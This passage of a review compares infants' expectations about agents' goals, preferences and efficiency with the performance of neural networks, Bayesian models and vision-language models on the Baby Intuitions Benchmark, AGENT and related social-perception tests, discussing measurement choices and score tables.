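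In the Inaccessible-Goal Task, the walls move between familiarization and test. Infants may have been surprised that an object had become unreachable, or they may have thought the agent was now somewhere else, where its old preference might not apply. The walls also change in the Efficient-Agent Task, and infants had no trouble there, but they could expect a short route just by assuming that all agents are efficient wherever they are. To expect a preference to continue, they have to carry over something they learned about this particular agent.

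If infants have such a general assumption, they should also apply it to the wasteful agent. Stojnić and colleagues think the Inefficient-Agent Task may have prompted this expectation only weakly, or in only some infants. They note that infants' responses did not differ detectably from those in the Efficient-Agent Task (p = .484). Later, when comparing infants with networks, they state more firmly that infants expect efficiency from previously inefficient agents. The data do not support this, because infants showed no clear expectation in the task itself, and failing to detect a difference between two tasks is not good evidence that infants respond to both in the same way.

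### Full marks without resembling infants

A network gets full marks on the benchmark if it rates the designated ending as more surprising in every pair. Infants showed this pattern clearly in only two of the six tasks, so full marks on the other four would make a network less like the infants who were tested. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a model designed to pass the benchmark. Its success is evidence that it reasons about agents sensibly by Gandhi and colleagues' standard, but not that an 11-month-old reasons the same way.

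Gandhi and colleagues deliberately included extensions of well-established infant findings alongside the findings themselves, hoping to suggest new experiments with infants. They also acknowledge that no measure exists on which infants score 100 per cent. To credit infants with an expectation, psychologists require only a reliable difference in a group's average. By that standard, a network that got 550 of 1,000 pairs right would have the expectation too, since guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 500 attempts. But someone who saw 55 per cent in a table of machine scores would conclude that the network had barely learned anything.

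Stojnić and colleagues tried to avoid this mismatch by comparing the size of the responses. They put infants' looking times and networks' errors on the same standardised scale within each task, then measured how far apart the averages were. A hypothetical observer equally surprised by everything came closer to the infants than any of their three networks. On this measure, a network scores worse if it has a strong expectation where infants have a weak one, even if both expect the same thing.

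Agreement with people is also easier to measure here than the attribution of goals. In both benchmarks, programmers chose each shape's goal and moved the shape accordingly, so the goals people would attribute to the shapes are the correct ones. But the networks are scored on how well they predict movements, and under Armstrong and Mindermann's double reversal, an observer could get a perfect score while being wrong about every preference.

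### What looking time and prediction error measure

An infant's long look and a model's large error are both supposed to indicate a violated expectation. Psychologists disagree about whether long looks indicate this. In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answers "not anymore", because he thinks the method depends on too many questionable assumptions.

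Stahl and Kibbe (2022), in *Great expectations*, reply that other measures support the usual interpretation. Infants tended to bang a toy car that had apparently passed through a wall and to drop an object that had seemed to float. They also learned new facts about such objects more readily. If an experimenter revealed a hole in the wall, they lost their special interest in the car. This behaviour is hard to explain if infants noticed only that the event looked different. Most of these examples concern physical objects, but Stahl and Kibbe also cite studies in which infants' brains responded differently to goal-directed actions than to other movements.

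Other measures do not always agree so well. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, showed six-month-olds either a new object or an object that someone had secretly switched. Infants looked longer in both cases, but they glanced at other people more often after the secret switch, so only the glances distinguished a violated expectation from novelty. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* looked for another possible sign of surprise in the pupils of nine- and ten-month-olds and found no clear response to unexpected events in general.

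Kunin and colleagues found that visual novelty makes infants look about 1.7 seconds longer, nearly as large an effect as that of a violated expectation. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark these two effects usually oppose each other, so infants could have an expectation and still look equally long at the expected and unexpected outcomes. They also found smaller effects of surprise in studies of older infants, so the method may be less sensitive at 11 months than earlier in the first year.

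Even when infants look longer because something has surprised them, they may be doing more than registering an error. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes it as an open question whether long looks also reflect a wish to explore and explain what happened. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation of expectation paradigm*, propose that surprise can prompt infants to revise their working model of the world. A network also adjusts in response to its errors during training, but not during the test. At that stage, further viewing would serve no purpose, and the network's score would be the same if the video stopped immediately after the unexpected move.

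The choice of formula also affects the network's score. Gandhi and colleagues used the largest error because averaging over the whole ending gave consistently lower scores. This is reasonable if the surprising moment is brief, as when an agent turns towards the wrong object, because an average would dilute it with many ordinary frames. Still, they chose the measure partly because networks did better on it. Infants' looking time is a total for the whole event, so it differs from both measures.

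An error can also come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested this with 150 pairs of videos, each with one possible and one impossible physical event. They used a version of V-JEPA, a network that predicts abstract descriptions of upcoming frames instead of the frames themselves. For each pair, they calculated the error over the whole picture and then only where the violation was visible. The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs. In 19 of these, the network appeared to detect the violation only because of errors elsewhere in the scene.

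These figures come from early in training, when the network was right less than half the time by either measure, so some of the disagreement could be noise. The measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs by the end of training. But the problem could affect any network that predicts whole frames, including one tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Networks that predict only the agent's movement avoid it. Xu and Cai also suggest that a possible event might cause larger errors just because more things move in it. Gandhi and colleagues partly guarded against this in their efficiency tests, where some of the wasteful routes take exactly as long as the efficient ones.

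### Eleven months and 28,000 episodes

Infants need only eight videos to get used to the benchmark's grid world, while networks get 28,000 background episodes of nine videos each. Gandhi and colleagues intended these episodes as a generous substitute for the brief familiarization that infants get in a laboratory. But infants have also watched people for 11 months, and the background episodes show only moving shapes. Developers are allowed to train networks on other material or build in knowledge beforehand.

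One could make the comparison fairer by training a network on what a child sees. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. If an 11-month-old has been awake for ten hours a day, she has had about 3,300 hours of experience, seven times as much. They compared this network with a larger one trained on 1.73 million hours of video, roughly 500 times the infant's experience. On a test of judging whether physical events were possible, the network trained on the children's video scored 50 per cent, the larger one 52 and people about 96.

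This evidence is about objects rather than agents, and 472 hours is a small sample of a childhood. Still, it suggests that the gap is not due only to the number of hours or the camera's point of view. Su and colleagues think the network may be missing the experience of acting, since children move things and see what happens, while the network only receives video. The sticky-mittens experiments raised the same possibility for infants' understanding of reaching.

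The networks' background training includes 4,000 episodes in which an agent uses a key to remove a barrier, whereas the infants who seemed not to understand the key had seen it only in the eight familiarization videos. Gandhi and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether infants would benefit from similar training. Until someone tests this, the extra demonstrations could explain why a network does better than infants on the Instrumental-Action Task.

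## Do networks trained on such videos come to expect what infants expect?

Networks trained on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's background episodes learn to expect efficient movement, as 11-month-olds do. They are much worse at learning the other expectation that infants clearly showed, that an agent will keep pursuing the same object. Some networks instead expect the agent to return to the same place, and others expect it to go to whatever is nearest.

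Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks when they released the benchmark. Each one condenses the eight familiarization videos into a list of numbers describing the agent, then combines this list with the current frame to predict what comes next. Two of them use behaviour cloning, which means they learn from examples to predict the agent's next movement. The simpler one handles each moment of the familiarization videos separately. The other is recurrent, meaning it processes the frames in order and carries information forward. The third network is also recurrent but predicts the whole next frame.

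Two later networks are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Transformers learn which parts of their input to relate to each other. Hein and Diepold (2023) trained one to predict both the next frame and the agent's next position in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*. In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained another to predict only frames and compared it with the earlier networks and a Bayesian model. The scores are pairwise accuracies in per cent, so guessing would give 50.

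| Task | Video prediction, recurrent | Behaviour cloning, recurrent | Behaviour cloning, simple | Li and colleagues' transformer | Hein and Diepold's transformer | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| Multi-Agent | 50.3 | 48.3 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible-Goal | 71.8 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 78.9 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
| Efficient-Agent, detour repeats the old path | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
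| Efficient-Agent, detour takes no extra time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Inefficient-Agent | 50.1 | 55.7 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental-Action, no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental-Action, barrier out of the way | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental-Action, barrier blocks the object in one ending | 62.5 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 99.7 |

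Other papers give slightly different figures for some of these networks. Li and colleagues' table gives 78.9 for Hein and Diepold's transformer on the Inaccessible-Goal Task, which looks like a misprint, since the text of the same paper and Hein and Diepold's paper both give 89.8.

The columns are also not fully comparable. Gandhi and colleagues' networks are scored by their largest error, while Hein and Diepold's transformer is scored by its average error, which gave it better scores on most tasks. This choice can change the scores a lot. For the last row, *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) lists the same transformer at 64.2 using the largest error.

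### Objects, places and whatever is nearest

The lowest score on the Goal-Directed Task, 26.3 per cent, is too low to be guessing. A network that guessed would get about 500 of 1,000 pairs right and would practically never get as few as 263. The simple behaviour-cloning network that got this score had learned the wrong expectation. During familiarization, the agent's favourite object is always in roughly the same place, and Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the network encoded the place. When the objects swapped positions, the network usually expected the agent to go back to the old spot rather than follow the object. They found this odd, because the background episodes show agents choosing the same object in many different positions.

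The two recurrent networks scored close to 50 per cent for another reason. In about 70 per cent of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. In the background episodes about preferences, both objects are right beside the agent, and Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the networks could not apply what they had learned there to the longer journeys in the test. The recurrent behaviour-cloning network may not have learned much about preferences at all, since Stojnić and colleagues report that it did roughly ten times worse than the simple one on those background episodes.

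Both transformers usually predict that the agent will follow the object. Hein and Diepold tested what their transformer relied on by removing parts of its input and measuring how its predictions changed. In about half of cases, the most influential part came from the last two frames of a familiarization video. These frames are a sensible place to look for a preference, because they show the agent arriving at its choice. The transformer also did almost as well with one familiarization video as with eight. A person might want to see more than one choice before concluding that somebody has a favourite, but the agents' preferences never change in the background episodes, so one choice is enough to identify them.

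### Whose preference is it?

None of the five networks in the table did better than chance on the Multi-Agent Task, which requires an observer to connect a preference to a particular agent. The background episodes give them little help with this because, although one agent replaces another, there is only one object on the screen. Both agents go to the same object, so a network never sees two agents with different preferences. In 27.9 per cent of episodes, Hein and Diepold's transformer drew the familiar agent where the new one should have been.

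Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, is an exception. It represents each frame as a graph of the agent, objects and walls, with links for their spatial relations. It scored 74.9 per cent on this task (79.4 in another of the paper's tables), and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can associate preferences with specific agents. But it scored only 48.5 per cent on the Goal-Directed Task, so it is unclear what preferences it could be associating with them.

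Their own experiments give more reason for doubt. When they kept only the links between neighbouring things, the network's Multi-Agent score rose to 98.2 per cent. But this version scored only 49.8 on the Goal-Directed Task and 41.1 on the Inaccessible-Goal Task, where an observer should be surprised if an agent abandons its favourite object for no reason. A network that tracked each agent's preferred object should have done well on all three tasks. This version must have been responding to something else about the change of agent, and the full network may have done the same.

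### Efficient routes and magic keys

Every network scored above 92 per cent on both versions of the Efficient-Agent Task. The networks learned how walls constrain movement and expected the agent to take the shortest path around them, even when the wasteful route took no longer than the efficient one.

They differ more about agents that were wasteful from the start. Hein and Diepold's transformer scored 29.5 per cent, again lower than guessing would produce. Activity in its early layers differed between efficient and wasteful agents, but this difference almost disappeared in the later layers, so it predicted efficient action from both. Its predictions were slightly worse for the wasteful agent, probably because no such agent appears in the background episodes. Hein and Diepold count the prediction of efficiency in the transformer's favour, since Stojnić and colleagues say that infants also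 expect wasteful agents to become efficient. However, the infants' looking times did not clearly show this.

Li and colleagues' transformer scored 80.4 per cent on the same task and IRENE scored 85.7, so a network can adjust to an inefficient agent after training only on efficient ones. Neither paper establishes whether these networks estimate the agent's competence or just predict more of the curved movement they were recently shown.

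A network can score well on the Instrumental-Action Task without understanding what it sees. Hein and Diepold's transformer averaged 92.6 per cent across the three versions, but its predicted frames made little sense. It usually predicted that the key would vanish at the agent's first step, before the agent had picked it up. In the background episodes the key is always next to the agent, so the agent collects it on its first step. The transformer also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end of a video, even if nobody had used the key.

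Li and colleagues' transformer made a similar mistake. It seems to have learned that the barrier fades after a certain number of frames. The agent has further to travel in the test, so the network expected the barrier to fade too early and scored only 21.4 per cent on the version where the barrier matters.

Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on different subsets of the background episodes and found that including episodes with keys could lower its performance. Without those episodes, its average score on the Instrumental-Action Task rose from 71.5 to 80.4 per cent. A network trained without keys predicts that the agent will go straight to the object, which is correct in two of the task's three versions.

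### Groups, helpers and beliefs

Li and colleagues also created eight new tasks with more than one moving shape, and twelve kinds of background episode to go with them. They trained their transformer on these and on the original episodes.

| Task | What an observer should expect | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approach: Social | An agent copies the movements of another agent it approached earlier | 38.6 |
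| Approach: Instrumental | The same, but less strongly, because the movement also leads to an object | 50.2 |
| Object Goal: Agent | A shape that moves by itself follows its usual object to a new place | 40.8 |
| Object Goal: Object | A shape that a spinner sets in motion goes to its usual place | 53.5 |
| True Belief | An agent that saw its object move to another room looks in that room | 97.5 |
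| False Belief | An agent that was away when the object moved looks in the old room | 2.4 |
| Helping | An agent approaches one that cleared its path, and not a bystander | 60.7 |
| Hindering | An agent approaches a bystander, and not one that blocked its path | 58.3 |

In both belief tasks, the object has moved to another room, and the agent goes either there or to the old room. The transformer almost always expects the agent to go where the object is, which explains both of its scores. This expectation is correct in the True Belief Task, where the transformer gets 97.5 per cent of pairs right. It is wrong in the False Belief Task, so a network that applied it equally often there would get 2.5 per cent right, almost exactly what the transformer scored. The high score on the True Belief Task is therefore no evidence that the transformer keeps track of what the agent knows.

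The low score does not prove that the transformer lacks a concept of belief either. Li and colleagues point out that it may not have learned that the grey screens block the agent's view. If the agent could see past the screens, it would know on its return where the object was, and the transformer's prediction would be reasonable. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants similarly assumed that an agent could see over or through the walls in the original benchmark. The familiarization videos don't correct this assumption, because the object is always in the room where the agent looks for it.

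The scores for helping and hindering may understate what the transformer had learned. In one example it correctly predicted that the agent would approach the bystander, but drew the agent touching the wrong corner. The error is measured over the whole frame, so this misplacement worsened the score even though the network's choice was right. Xu and Cai found a similar problem in videos of physical events. Li and colleagues base these tasks on experiments in which infants preferred helpers, but the 37-laboratory study did not find that preference, so the networks' failure to expect it is weak evidence that they differ from infants.

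### A model that starts with the assumptions

The near-perfect scores in the table's last column are from the model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. It applies inverse planning to a series of videos, and its inferences about an agent in one video become its prior for the next.

For each agent, the model keeps a probability for each object the agent might choose, and an estimate of the agent's efficiency, β. It begins with no favourite among the objects. Suppose an agent goes to a red square eight times and never to a blue circle. The prior has the same effect as having already seen one choice of each object, so the probability that the agent will choose red again is

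(8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9

If walls enclose the red square, the model removes it from the options and predicts that the agent will choose the blue object. If a new agent appears, the model starts again with a probability of 0.5 for each object. This reset is why it can pass the Multi-Agent Task, which most of the networks failed.

Once an agent has a goal, the model calculates the shortest route to it from each position, counting 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal one. It then applies the Boltzmann rule to each step. If the agent takes pointless detours, the model lowers its estimate of β and so assigns a higher probability to further detours.

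The model combines three measures of surprise:

- how far its probabilities for the agent's goal shift during the test video
- how far its probabilities for the agent's efficiency shift
- how improbable the most unexpected movement is, given everything the model has inferred so far

In the example, the first measure is 0.1 if the agent goes to the red square as usual, 0.9 if it switches to the blue circle, and 0.5 if a new agent chooses blue. A small classifier converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1. With the published weights, the three endings above would get goal plausibilities of about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.51. The model multiplies an ending's plausibilities on all three measures, so an ending that is very surprising on any one of them counts as implausible overall.

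It has several advantages over the networks in the table. It reads the position and type of everything on the screen from data files, so it doesn't have to identify the agent from the picture. Its designers wrote in the rules of the grid world, including what the key does. They also set one of the three classifiers by hand and tuned the other two on 220 artificial episodes that resembled the tests and included implausible endings, which Gandhi and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the background episodes. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare IRENE with the model because the model makes strong assumptions and uses a custom measure of surprise.

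The data files cannot explain the whole difference, because IRENE used them too and still scored at chance on the Goal-Directed Task. The tuning probably matters little, since it only sets the weight of each kind of surprise. Most of the advantage must come from the assumptions about agents. One of these is that β is always positive, with possible values from about 0.2 to 0.8. This means the model treats every agent as trying to reach an object, however badly the agent behaves. It rules out indifferent and anti-rational agents from the start, even though Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot rule them out.

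### New situations in AGENT

Shu and colleagues compared a network with a structured model on AGENT, the three-dimensional benchmark, focusing particularly on how each handled unfamiliar situations. Both received the exact positions of everything in the scene. The network, ToMnet-G, works much like Gandhi and colleagues' networks: it condenses the familiarization videos into a description of the agent and predicts the agent's path. The structured model, BIPaCK, rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator. It estimates how much the agent values each object and how much effort its movements take, plans the best path, and measures how far the agent's actual path departs from it.

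| Training | Network (%) | Structured model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios and versions | 90 | 96 |
| All but one version of a scenario, tested on that version | 65 | 94 |
| All but one scenario, tested on that scenario | 71 | 94 |

With full training, the network came close to the 91 per cent that Shu and colleagues estimated for a single human observer, but partly by using a shortcut. It had learned that agents avoid hard obstacles, so in the preference scenario it was right every time a harder obstacle stood in front of the less preferred object. When both objects were equally easy to reach, and only the agent's earlier choice could help, it scored between 57 and 67 per cent.

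The network could fail badly on unfamiliar versions. In one version, the surprising ending shows the agent going straight through a wall. When Shu and colleagues left this version out of training, the network scored 5 per cent on it. It had learned from the other versions that agents take a more direct path in the test, so it rated the impossible path as less surprising than the sensible one.

BIPaCK also sometimes wrongly predicted that an agent would walk around a low wall instead of jumping over it, because its estimate of the relative effort was off. But it adjusted its predictions to each agent's behavior in the familiarization videos, and without them it would have scored another 10 to 15 percentage points lower in those cases.

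### Built-in assumptions or better data

These results may mean that a system needs built-in assumptions about agents to learn what infants know. The structured models support this reading, since they need far less training and generalize better to new situations. Shu and colleagues conclude that a system must have or acquire representations of how agents plan, and that training from scratch on the study's videos alone will not be enough.

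Li and colleagues object that the structured models do well on artificial tests built from much the same assumptions as the models themselves. Agents in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are programmed to pursue objects by short routes, and the Bayesian model assumes that agents do exactly this. Its success shows that these assumptions are enough to pass the test, but not that they describe people well. For example, the model can represent only objects as goals, so if a woman crossed the room to stand in the sun, it would have to conclude that she wanted whatever object was nearby. The objection is somewhat weaker for AGENT, because Shu and colleagues moved their agents with handwritten rules in one simulator, while BIPaCK plans with a different method in another. But BIPaCK also assumes that every goal is an object.

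The other reading is that the networks would have learned the right expectations from better data. Many of their mistakes follow from peculiarities of the background episodes, such as keys that are always beside the agent. Hein and Diepold recommend varying the agents more and letting the networks act and see what happens. The networks were also small. Hein and Diepold's had about 770,000 parameters and trained for roughly 18 hours on six graphics cards, so its scores are weak evidence of what a much larger network could learn.

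A result from AGENT seems to support this second reading. In the scenario where an agent's effort reveals its preferences, ToMnet-G scored 48 per cent after training on another version of that scenario and 75 per cent after training on the three other scenarios, so more varied training apparently helped more than closely related training. However, most of the gain came from the version in which the less preferred object is harder to reach, where the network could again succeed by avoiding the hard obstacle. When both objects were equally easy to reach, it scored only 55 per cent.

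The evidence from intuitive physics is mixed. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that a network trained only to predict ordinary video can make larger prediction errors on impossible events than on possible ones. But the larger of Su and colleagues' two networks did little better than chance on a newer intuitive physics test with moving cameras and more realistic lighting.

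Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested the value of a built-in concept more directly. They showed sequences of pictures based on Woodward's experiment to two networks. In each sequence, an actor goes to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts whether the actor will go left or right. People and animals follow the object, while things such as suitcases return to the same place. The networks were identical except that one also received a label marking the actor as animate or inanimate. The label had no meaning for the network at first, so the network had to learn how it related to where the actor went.

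With 320 training examples, the network with the label reached 100 per cent accuracy and the network without it reached about 80 per cent. Four times as many examples raised the second network's accuracy only to 87 per cent. In a harder version with actors that neither network had seen before, the first network again reached 100 per cent after a little further training, but the second reached only 65 per cent.

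The label need not be innate. In another experiment, Treger and Ullman added pictures that showed whether the actor could move by itself. They first taught one network to recognise self-propelled actors, which it did perfectly after 320 examples. They then had it use this concept to predict where actors would go, and it soon made almost no errors. A second network saw the same pictures but had to learn everything at once. Its accuracy rose from about 60 per cent to 85 per cent with the largest set of examples.

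This suggests that the choice between built-in assumptions and better data is too narrow, because a network can learn a useful concept from data if it is trained on that concept first. But Treger and Ullman knew which concept to teach, because they had made their actors' behaviour depend entirely on it. It is harder to know what to teach a network about real people, who are animate but also forgetful and clumsy. Adding such people to the training videos would help the network predict their detours, but the videos would not show which detours were mistakes.

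## Can large pretrained models read goals from images and motion?

Hein and Diepold's transformer learned about agents only from shapes on a grid. Large pretrained models are trained on much more data, including vast numbers of pictures of real people. If the small networks failed mainly because their training was too narrow, the large models should do better.

The most direct test would be to show these models the Baby Intuitions Benchmark or AGENT. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a vision-language model or a large network that predicts video, though it would be fairly easy to run. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* and Xu and Cai both used V-JEPA's prediction errors to test it on physical events, and researchers could do the same with videos of an agent going to the wrong object. Vision-language models answer in words,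 so researchers would have to ask them which of two endings was more surprising.

Some recent benchmarks are inspired by infants but don't seem to cover goals. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions about early visual abilities, and *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary. The evidence about goals comes mostly from tests for older children and adults.

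### Triangles that coax and mock

Zhang and colleagues gave nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, twelve clips that psychologists developed in the tradition of Heider and Simmel's film. Each silent clip shows two triangles moving for about twenty seconds. In four clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In another four, one triangle chases or follows the other, and in the rest they drift independently.

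The models described each clip in their own words, and the instructions did not mention minds or intentions. Three other language models then scored the descriptions on two scales from an earlier study of people by Castelli and colleagues. One scale, from 0 to 5, measures how much deliberate intention a description attributes to the triangles. The other, from 0 to 3, measures how well the description fits what the animators meant to show. These are the averages for the clips with persuasion, mockery or deception:

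| | Intention (0 to 5) | Fit (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Average of the nine models | 2.31 | 0.94 |
| Highest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| Lowest model, Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

All nine models scored below the typical adults on both scales. Zhang and colleagues note that the models' average is about three times closer to the autistic adults' average than to the typical adults', but they stress that this is only a distance between scores, not a diagnosis. The comparison is of limited use even as a description, because the models attributed less intention than the autistic adults did but fitted the script better.

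The models' intention scores averaged 1.97 when one triangle chased or followed the other and 0.92 when the triangles drifted. They could therefore distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, and their scores on the chasing clips were fairly close to those of typical adults. But they attributed hardly more intention to a triangle that was coaxing or mocking than to one that was chasing or following. Coaxing is harder to recognize than a chase because the viewer has to suppose that one triangle wants to change what the other wants, not just that its movement is aimed at the other. On this evidence, the models are better at attributing simple goals than goals that involve another agent's desires.

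However, the models received each clip as one image containing sixteen numbered stills, not as video. The stills were more than a second apart, and much of the teasing may happen faster than that. Zhang and colleagues checked this format using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take video but was not one of the nine models. Its scores with the stills were 85.8 per cent similar to its scores with the video, but the check used only three clips. Numbering the stills clearly helped. With numbers, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the persuading and mocking clips, less to the chases and the least to the drifting, while none did so without numbers.

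It is therefore odd that reversing the order of events barely changed the models' scores. Zhang and colleagues gave four of the models the same stills in reverse, still numbered from 1 to 16. The average for intention went from 2.65 to 2.56, and the average for fit from 1.08 to 1.06. The small change in intention is not surprising, since nearly all of Heider and Simmel's viewers saw people in the reversed film too. But those viewers told different stories about it, and a good description of a reversed clip should fit the original script less well. The nearly unchanged score for fit suggests that the models' descriptions depended little on the order of events.

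When the same four models saw only one frame from the middle of each clip, they still scored 1.96 for intention. They also attributed more intention to the drifting triangles than before (1.48 instead of 0.98). Apparently they based much of their interpretation on how the scene looked, and the extra frames mainly helped them recognise when nothing social was going on. Zhang and colleagues ran these checks only once per clip, so they could have missed a modest effect of order.

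Using language models as judges adds further uncertainty. The judges reproduced the published scores for fourteen example descriptions to within half a point, but no person scored what the nine models wrote. Some judges came from the same companies as the models they were scoring, although leaving out those scores did not change the median for any kind of clip. Zhang and colleagues also found that their first instructions to the judges included the human average. After they removed it, the models' average score for intention fell from 2.46 to 2.31. Errors of this size could change the order of the models, but they are small compared with the two-point gap between the models and typical adults.

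### A tug-of-war that looks like teamwork

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, tested a vision-language model on animations of two trapezoids moving around a room. The room has walls, coloured corners and circles that a trapezoid can push or carry if it is strong enough. Each trapezoid has one of 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red corner or keeping the other trapezoid away from it. A program generated the movements from these goals, so each trapezoid's true goal is known.

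Two hundred people identified the right goal 78 per cent of the time on average, and correctly judged whether the two trapezoids were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely with each other. When Ying and colleagues split the participants in half, the two groups' judgements about goals correlated at 0.92.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements had a correlation of less than 0.6 with people's, both for goals and for relationships. It did particularly badly when the two trapezoids wanted to take the same circle to different places. In these scenes, both often hold the circle and pull in different directions, which looks rather like cooperation. A smaller network that Ying and colleagues had trained on such animations recognised none of these rivalries and often mistook the rivals for collaborators. To tell the difference, a viewer has to realise that two cooperating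 agents of this strength would have moved the circle more smoothly.

Ying and colleagues built a model called SIMPLE that reasons in this way. It proposes goals, a relationship and a strength for each trapezoid, then simulates how they would move in a world with friction and collisions. If D is the total distance between the simulated and observed positions, the likelihood of the observed movement is

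P(movement | hypothesis) ∝ e^(−kD)

where the constant k sets how heavily the model penalises a mismatch. It then revises the hypothesis, concentrating on the moments where the simulation went most wrong. SIMPLE's judgements about goals correlated with people's at 0.82. A version of inverse planning that ignored physics was right about only 35 per cent of goals even when the two trapezoids were minding their own business, because it could not tell what each of them was strong enough to do.

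SIMPLE had large advantages over Gemini. It worked from exact positions, and it seems to simulate its agents with the same planner that produced the animations, much as the Bayesian model in the previous section shared its assumptions with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. It was still right about only 59 per cent of the rivalries, compared with 76 per cent for people. Comparing Gemini with people is fairer, since people had no training on these animations either. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its failure here makes it less likely that the sixteen-still format explains all of the trouble with the triangles.

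### Intentions in everyday scenes

Models older than these did very well at reading intentions from photographs. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 37 models a hundred multiple-choice questions, each about a single picture, usually of an ambiguous real-life social situation. Every model beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best, such as GPT-4o, scored close to college students. Larger models generally did better. The same models did very badly at working out how things look from someone else's position, and their scores on the two abilities were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The study also appears in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025).

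Some of Gao and colleagues' questions use cartoons like those that Liu, Ullman and colleagues showed to infants and that Shu and colleagues used in AGENT. This may be the closest anyone has come to giving the infant tests to pretrained models. But a model that sees one picture and chooses from written answers sees no earlier behaviour on which to base an expectation. Gao and colleagues also do not report the model's scores on the cartoons separately.

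A much larger study, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), found the same contrast. It tested 230 models on CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions about twelve abilities. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

| | What others want | What others see | Hidden objects still exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 92.0 | 88.1 |
| GPT-o1 | 87.5 | 55.2 | 57.0 |
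| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 43.1 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.0 | 31.0 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.0 | 34.2 | 32.4 |

Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that models are good at abilities that children acquire late and poor at those they acquire early. Following the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development, they put understanding intentions in the last stage, along with mechanical reasoning and tool use. That placement is hard to reconcile with the infant experiments, in which six-month-olds already expect a person to keep reaching for the same toy. Presumably CoreCognition's questions about intentions test something else, such as the knowledge of social life that an adult uses to interpret a photograph. If so, the high scores do not show that models share infants' expectations.

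Seven of the thirty models in the paper's main table show the opposite pattern, scoring higher on what others see than on what others want. QVQ-72B-Preview, for example, scores 83.3 per cent on the first and 30.7 on the second. Six of the seven are open models built for step-by-step reasoning or grouped with such models. These rows may contain an error, because the paper's text describes reasoning models as scoring near the maximum on intentions. The contrast is more reliable for the models in the table above, where it agrees with Gao and colleagues' results.

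Familiar scenes may be easier because a model can answer from association. A model trained on enough pictures of kitchens will associate a woman's hand on a red cup with wanting a drink. It can do this without assuming that she is competent or registering that she passed over a blue cup. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people may also infer some intentions from cues in the surroundings, and that pictures like theirs are probably more common in training data than bare laboratory scenes. Such associations would often be correct, but they only identify the goal that people usually have in a given scene. Inferring what this particular woman prefers requires information about how she differs from other people.

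Li, Gao and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by altering 45 of their pictures so that the same question had the opposite answer. In one original, a bridge looks narrower in the distance only because of perspective, while in the altered version it really does narrow. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, which suggests they had responded to the familiar pattern. Others did the reverse. Most were above chance on both, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both. Larger models were not reliably less prone to shortcuts.

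This is good evidence that models can score high on CoreCognition by using shortcuts, but weak evidence about intentions, because the 45 pairs cover twelve abilities, an average of fewer than four each. A convincing test would need many pairs of everyday scenes in which the usual goal is the correct answer for one picture but not the other.

### Answers without a list to choose from

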